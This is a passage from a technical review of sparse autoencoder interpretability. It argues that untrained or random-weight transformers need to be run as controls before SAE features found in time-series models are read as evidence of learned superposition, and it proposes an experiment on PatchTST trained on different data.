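A rich dictionary does not prove that a model has learned a rich set of features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies that have random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which tokens in a text activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. The scores dropped to near chance when every token instead got a new random vector each time it appeared, so the method does not give high scores regardless of input.

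One explanation is that random networks pass on structure that is already in the data. If the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and the columns of *D* are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The features are the same and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues also compressed three sparse features into two dimensions, as in the example above, and passed them through a random network with a nonlinear layer. The output still appeared to be in superposition. But they found a difference that the usual scores don't detect: features in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas features in trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers.

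Time series could easily produce the same effect. Spikes are rare in the raw data, and even an untrained PatchTST would give segments with spikes different vectors from flat ones. An SAE could then learn a "spike feature" from a model that has learned nothing about spikes. *TSAE* hints at this, since its SAEs preserved the forecasts of the linear model DLinear about as well as those of PatchTST. A large dictionary can evidently work well on a model that computes no nonlinear features.

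No time-series study appears to have trained SAEs on an untrained model as a control. Yıldırım cites Heap and colleagues but measures effects on the forecast instead of running this control, and neither Mishra nor *TSAE* reports it. Measuring those effects is a sensible precaution against features that are interpretable but don't matter to the forecast, but it doesn't show which parts of a dictionary come from the model's training and which come from the data.

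The closest time-series experiments compare accuracy rather than features. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen outputs of seven models, including three sizes of MOMENT, first with pretrained weights and then with random ones. Across up to 27 benchmarks per model, average accuracy was 68.9% with pretrained weights and 66.4% with random ones. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on brain recordings, the advantage of pretrained weights ranged from 19.3 points on one task to almost nothing on another. Untrained transformers therefore preserve a lot of usable information about a series, so SAEs would likely find plausible features in them.

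The missing control could be modelled on work in particle physics. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) trains the same SAEs on activations from a trained model, on activations from an untrained copy, and on real activations with each of the 128 dimensions shuffled separately between tokens. The shuffling preserves the distribution of values in each dimension but destroys any pattern across dimensions. Standard SAE quality measures did not distinguish the trained model from either control. Korznikov and colleagues add a control for the SAE itself by fixing some of its parts at random values. In language models, the best of these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

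### How both results could hold

Differences in training data could plausibly explain why Yıldırım's finding seems to conflict with the thousands of labelled features that Mishra reports in Chronos. Each of Yıldırım's models was trained on a single benchmark, where the same few patterns, such as a daily cycle, are present nearly all the time. Overlapping features that are always active would interfere constantly. Chronos was trained on series from many fields, so most patterns are absent from most inputs, and overlapping features would interfere less. No one has tested this explanation. It is also possible that neither result is good evidence about superposition, because the flat curves could come from an insensitive measure and the many labelled features from structure in the data.

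Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *CADENCE*, trained SAEs on a pretrained transformer for electrocardiograms and concluded that it stores concepts in superposition. Enlarging the dictionary from 4,096 to 32,768 features raised the explained variance only from 0.966 to 0.969, and 70% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. Yıldırım treats a flat curve as evidence against superposition, whereas Duan and colleagues use theirs to choose a dictionary size. The two curves don't cover the same range, however. The heart model's activations have 768 dimensions, and even its smallest dictionary has more than five times that many features. A jump in explained variance between one and five times the width would fit superposition, but they did not test that range. Their main evidence is that the best single SAE feature identifies diagnoses better than the best single dimension (0.88 against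 0.78, where 0.5 is chance). This comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because it takes the best of 8,192 features but the best of only 768 dimensions. It also doesn't include an untrained model for reference.

The clearest test would keep the architecture fixed and vary the data. Researchers could train one copy of a small PatchTST on ETTh1 and another on a large mixture of series like the one used to train Chronos. In a third copy, they would leave the transformer weights random and train only the output head. They would then train SAEs with the same settings at the same places in all three models, including the residual stream, with dictionaries from half to 16 times the width of the activations. If varied data leads to superposition, larger dictionaries should preserve the forecasts clearly better in the model trained on the mixture, with much smaller gains in the other two. If the gains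 are equal in all three, the extra features probably come from the input.

The test would also need a case with a known answer. One option is to train a model with 32 FFN units on artificial series that contain 100 rare shapes, each followed by its own response, so that a good forecast requires telling all 100 apart. If the SAEs fail to detect superposition in that model, a flat curve on ETTh1 can't rule out superposition there.
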